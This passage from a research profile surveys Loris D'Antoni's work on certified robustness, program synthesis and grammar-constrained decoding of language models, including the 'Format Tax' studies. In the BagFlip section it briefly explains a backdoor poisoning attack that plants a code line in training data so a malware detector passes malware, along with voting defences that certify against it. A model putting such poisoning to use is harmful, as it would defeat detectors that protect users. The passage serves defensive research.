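With swaps, worst-case accuracy rose from 60.1% to 86.8%, while accuracy on unchanged text fell only from 87.5% to 86.9%. But abstraction alone reached 86.9% in the worst case, so combining the methods did not help with swaps. The combination is more useful for deletions and insertions, where abstraction cannot be used alone.

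On a collection of film reviews, abstraction alone raised worst-case accuracy from 23.0% to 47.0% but lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 77.0% to 58.8%.

Training with A3T does not itself prove that a network is robust. The researchers found the worst-case figures by trying every allowed version of each news article, and they limited changes to the first 30 or 35 characters to make this feasible. Four deletions and one substitution anywhere in a 300-character text would produce more than 20 billion versions. The researchers also had to decide by hand which changes to assign to each method.

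### Biased data, backdoors and later defences

With Anna Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended Antidote's method to other faults in training data. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) lets the user specify what kinds of bias the data might contain. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) examines how predictions would vary across all plausible corrected versions of a dataset. The three researchers could calculate this exactly for linear models trained on data with wrong labels, and found that many predictions on real datasets were affected.

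In *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni proposed a method that works with any learning algorithm and also protects against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone might add a particular line of code to harmless programs in the training data, then put the same line in malware so that the detector lets it through. The method trains many models on small random samples of the data, with some features and labels changed at random. It then makes random changes to the input and takes a majority vote of the models. If the majority is large enough, the method can calculate how many poisoned examples it would withstand. Because the method estimates the vote from a limited number of models, its guarantee has a small chance of error, as VeriFair's does.

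Rose and Oprea (2026) write in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that voting has since become the most popular way to get provable protection against poisoning, but they note that existing voting defences still cover only specific kinds of attack. Their framework includes BagFlip's random changes as a special case and allows separate limits on how many examples an attacker corrupts and how much each one changes. Abstract interpretation is also no longer limited to decision trees. Rose and Oprea cite work from 2025 that applies it to gradient-based training, the method used for neural networks.

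## Program synthesis with Thomas Reps and constraints on language models

At Wisconsin, D'Antoni, Thomas Reps and their students looked for ways to prove that the program a synthesizer is searching for does not exist. D'Antoni later applied the same idea to language models, to determine whether a partly written program can still be completed into a correct one.

The Wisconsin group worked on syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, a standard format for synthesis problems that have a specification and a grammar of allowed programs. A problem is realizable if at least one allowed program meets the specification, and unrealizable otherwise. Many synthesizers accept the format and compete annually. They had become good at finding solutions, but Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019) observed in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* that almost nobody had tried to prove a problem unrealizable.

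### Proving that no program works

Take the maximum of x and y again, with a grammar that allows only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. It generates infinitely many expressions, but four inputs are enough to rule them all out:

| Expression | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| maximum (wanted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

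The expression must equal 0 on (0,0), and the grammar has no way to subtract, so the expression can't contain a 1. To equal 1 on (1,0) it must contain x exactly once, and to equal 1 on (0,1) it must contain y exactly once. That leaves x + y, perhaps with some zeros added, which equals 2 on (1,1) instead of 1.

Hu and colleagues built a tool called NOPE that finds such proofs automatically. It turns the grammar into a program that builds an expression through arbitrary choices, such as whether to use x or add two smaller expressions. The program computes the expression's value on every test input as it goes, and ends by asserting that at least one value is wrong. If an ordinary program analyser can prove that this assertion holds for every possible set of choices, no expression the grammar allows works.

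NOPE collects its test inputs from failed candidates, as other synthesizers do. For example, the candidate x + 1 is correct on (0,1) but fails on (0,0), so NOPE adds (0,0). Once NOPE has all four inputs, the analyser completes the proof in half a second.

Hu and colleagues tested NOPE on 132 problems, made by restricting the grammars of problems from a synthesis competition. NOPE proved 59 of them unrealizable, in an average of about 16 seconds, while existing synthesizers proved none. It succeeded on all 45 problems whose grammars lacked a necessary constant, but on only one of the 30 that allowed too few additions and 13 of the 57 that allowed too few "ifs". It never succeeded with more than nine test inputs, and its running time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

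This method fails on some problems, however fast the computer is. Suppose f(x) must be greater than x for every whole number x, and the grammar allows only 0, 1 and addition, so that every expression is a constant. The problem is unrealizable because no constant is larger than every whole number. But no finite set of inputs can show this, since some constant is always larger than all of them. More generally, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary SyGuS problem has a solution.

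Proofs of unrealizability can also show that a solution is as simple as possible. For example, synthesizers easily find a program that computes the maximum with one "if", and a proof that no program without an "if" works shows that one is the minimum.

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) presents a later tool, NAY, which proved 70 of the same 132 problems unrealizable. NAY solves a set of equations that describe which values the grammar's expressions can take on the test inputs.

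### Semantics-guided synthesis

SyGuS problems use theories that solvers already understand, such as integer arithmetic. This leaves out most programming languages, since no standard theory covers loops or assignments to variables. With Jinwoo Kim and Qinheping Hu, D'Antoni and Reps developed semantics-guided synthesis, in which the user also supplies logical rules that define what each construct in the grammar does. Under the rules for a loop, for example, the loop might change nothing if its condition is false, and otherwise run its body once and start again. A synthesizer that uses such rules need not be built for one particular language.

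Loops also make it harder to prove that no program works. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) presents a proof system for doing this. A traditional program logic proves facts about one program, such as that an even x stays even, while unrealizability logic proves such facts about every program in an infinite set. For example, if a grammar allows only programs that add 2 or 4 to x, any number of times, then an even x always stays even, so none of these programs can turn 2 into 7. Wuldo, a tool described in *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024), constructs proofs in this logic automatically.

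### How a grammar distorts a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. Grammar-constrained decoding blocks any token after which the output could no longer fit a given grammar, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The finished output is therefore always grammatical, which matters when another program has to read it.

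But blocking tokens one at a time gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. After A, the model continues in a way that fits the grammar 10% of the time, while after B it always does. The model would write a valid text starting with A 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and one starting with B 10% of the time (0.1 × 1). Among valid texts, A should come first about 47% of the time (9/19). Constrained decoding still picks A 90% of the time, because A has at least one valid continuation.

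Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, described this problem and proposed a correction. The team included D'Antoni, then still at Wisconsin, and two researchers at UC San Diego, Nadia Polikarpova and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick. They showed that the correct probability of a token t after the text so far, w, is proportional to

P(t | w) × c(wt),

where P is the model's own probability and c(wt) is the chance that the model, left alone after writing t, would finish with a grammatical text. In the example, c is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Constrained decoding in effect treats c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists.

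They demonstrated the problem by asking a model for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, and only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

Calculating c exactly is impractical because it would mean considering every possible continuation. The team's algorithm, ASAp, instead estimates c from the outputs it samples. It starts with the same estimates as constrained decoding. After each output, it lowers them based on how much probability the model had given to blocked tokens along the way. In the example, the estimate for A would gradually fall because most continuations of A are invalid, and ASAp would choose A less often. The estimates never fall below the true values, and the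 researchers proved that they converge to them.

ASAp can converge very slowly, though. Park and colleagues tested it on 36 problems, 30 of them SyGuS problems such as writing a program that turns "Jan Kotas" into "J.K.". On some of them, ASAp had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. It also had no consistent effect on how often the programs were correct. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 programs were correct, compared with 12 from ordinary constrained decoding. On another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and constrained decoding produced 363. The effect varies because ASAp restores the model's own probabilities, which helps only if the model assigns higher probability to correct answers.

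### Faster decoding and better sampling

Constrained decoding is also difficult in practice because tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar. A programming language's grammar is built from units such as names, numbers and operators, but a token might contain half a name, or the end of one unit and the start of the next. Existing tools either took more than a second per token or needed over half an hour to prepare for a new grammar.

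In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), Park, Zhou and D'Antoni tackled this with transducers, the subject of D'Antoni's doctoral work. One transducer turns tokens into characters, another turns characters into grammatical units, and composing the two shows which units each token could produce. Their tool, GreatGramma, takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. It prepares for a new grammar 17.71 times faster than earlier tools, although the paper gives this figure once as an average and once as a maximum. Others have continued to reduce the overhead, and the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) runs almost as fast as decoding without a grammar.

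*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) offered a quicker way to correct the probabilities. The method starts with one output from constrained decoding, cuts it off at a random point and generates a new ending. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, using a rule from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard statistical technique.

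In the earlier example, suppose A and B each have one valid ending and the method always restarts from the first token. For each text, the rule divides the model's probability of writing it by the probability that constrained decoding produces it. This ratio is 0.09/0.9, or 0.1, for the text starting with A, and 0.1/0.1, or 1, for the one starting with B. The method always accepts a new text if its ratio is higher than the current text's, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the current one.

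The method therefore moves from A to B whenever it proposes B, which is 10% of the time. At B, it proposes A 90% of the time but accepts only a tenth of those proposals, so it moves from B to A 9% of the time. These moves balance in the long run when A makes up 47% of the outputs, which is the correct share.

The researchers tested this on fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. A fuzzer needs valid, diverse inputs to start from. When the researchers asked a model for test files for the database SQLite without enforcing the grammar, only 2 of 500 were valid. They then generated 100 valid files with each method and ran a fuzzer for an hour, five times. With the best version of MCMC, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for constrained decoding and 29.9% for ASAp. Results for a program that reads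 XML were similar, at 12.8%, 10.7% and 11.1%.

These gains came from one model and two programs, and each output took ten rounds of regeneration. The version of MCMC that best matched the model's probabilities did not reach the most code, so accurate probabilities can't fully explain the gains.

*GrammarRL* (2026) takes a different approach and trains the model with the grammar already in force, rewarding it for the quality of complete outputs.

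### ChopChop and the meaning of programs

A grammar can make sure that brackets match, but it generally can't stop a program from using a variable that doesn't exist. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou, Polikarpova and D'Antoni, 2025) extended constrained decoding to rules about what programs mean.

In their introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written "1+2". ChopChop blocks "+" as the next token, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another "2", since the model could still write "1+221". ChopChop decides by treating the unfinished text as the set of all programs that begin with it and checking whether any of them meets the specification. This check, repeated at every token, is the realizability question from the work with Reps.

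The team tested ChopChop with three fairly small models. One set of tasks asked them to rewrite a short program without changing what it computes. The other asked for programs in TypeScript, a widely used language for web software, and counted a run as successful if the program compiled, whether or not it did the right job. Adding up the results for all three models gives:

| Method | Rewriting (of 150 runs) | TypeScript (of 1,080 runs) |
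| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop | 124 | 932 |

A grammar alone made the TypeScript results worse, probably because it covered only part of the language and blocked some programs that would have compiled. An existing tool built for TypeScript did better than ChopChop, with 1,035 successes, but it supports more of the language. ChopChop's advantage is that users can write new kinds of rules for it.

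On the TypeScript tasks, ChopChop more than doubled the running time of the largest model, adding between 107 and 173 milliseconds per token to the usual 81, though Nagy and colleagues consider the extra time a very small sacrifice.

Blocking mistakes does not always lead the model to a correct program. In one case, a model declared a value as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop blocks this kind of change, but by then the model has started a program that depends on it. In such cases, models often fill the rest of the program with blank space, comments or useless code.

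*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proposes that AI agents act by writing programs, which a type-checker must approve before they run.

### The Format Tax

Much of this research assumes that blocking tokens is what makes a model's answers worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested that assumption for formats such as JSON, which software uses to exchange data. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they only asked for a format and when they also enforced it by blocking tokens:

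| Model | Format requested | Format enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The first six are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all of them lost accuracy. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four commercial models, also lost accuracy. The three newer commercial models did slightly better when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the researchers enforced formats other than JSON, because it wrote placeholders instead of working out the answers. The researchers could enforce only JSON on Claude and Grok.

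In the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 already showed it before any blocking. This limits how much ASAp or MCMC could help in such cases, even if they corrected the probabilities perfectly. But Lee and colleagues warn against applying the result to tasks such as writing code, where the grammar helps to define a correct answer.

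The best remedy was to let the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. Doing this in two requests clearly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved 43 but worsened 11. Asking for LaTeX also lowered the quality of the models' writing. Using two requests recovered part of that loss, but the scratchpad did not reliably help.

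Hengxin Fan of Tianjin Normal University, who was studying the same question at the time, disputes that newer commercial models are immune. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Fan argues that requiring a format does little harm when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the problem is near the model's limits. On difficult competition mathematics, asking for JSON reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 89%. On a harder test, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

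The results for Haiku look contradictory because the two studies required different output. Fan's JSON instructions called for many separate fields, including a restatement of the problem and a check of each step, and much of the drop in Haiku's score came from answers that ran out of space before they were finished. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the space, so lack of space can't be the only cause. Haiku and Sonnet also scored almost the same without JSON, so accuracy without JSON is a poor measure of the spare capacity that Fan's explanation relies on.

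The remedy in both papers is to let models reason freely first. When Fan did this before having them write JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o mini about 87%.

### Public statements on AI

A search of D'Antoni's talks, interviews and posts found no statements on AI risk, AI regulation or trustworthy AI in general. The closest is a hope he shared with his FairSquare co-authors that organizations would one day have to prove their decision-making software fair. His co-authored papers discuss AI reliability as a technical problem. The ChopChop paper, for example, states that language models "offer no guarantees of correctness" when they write code.
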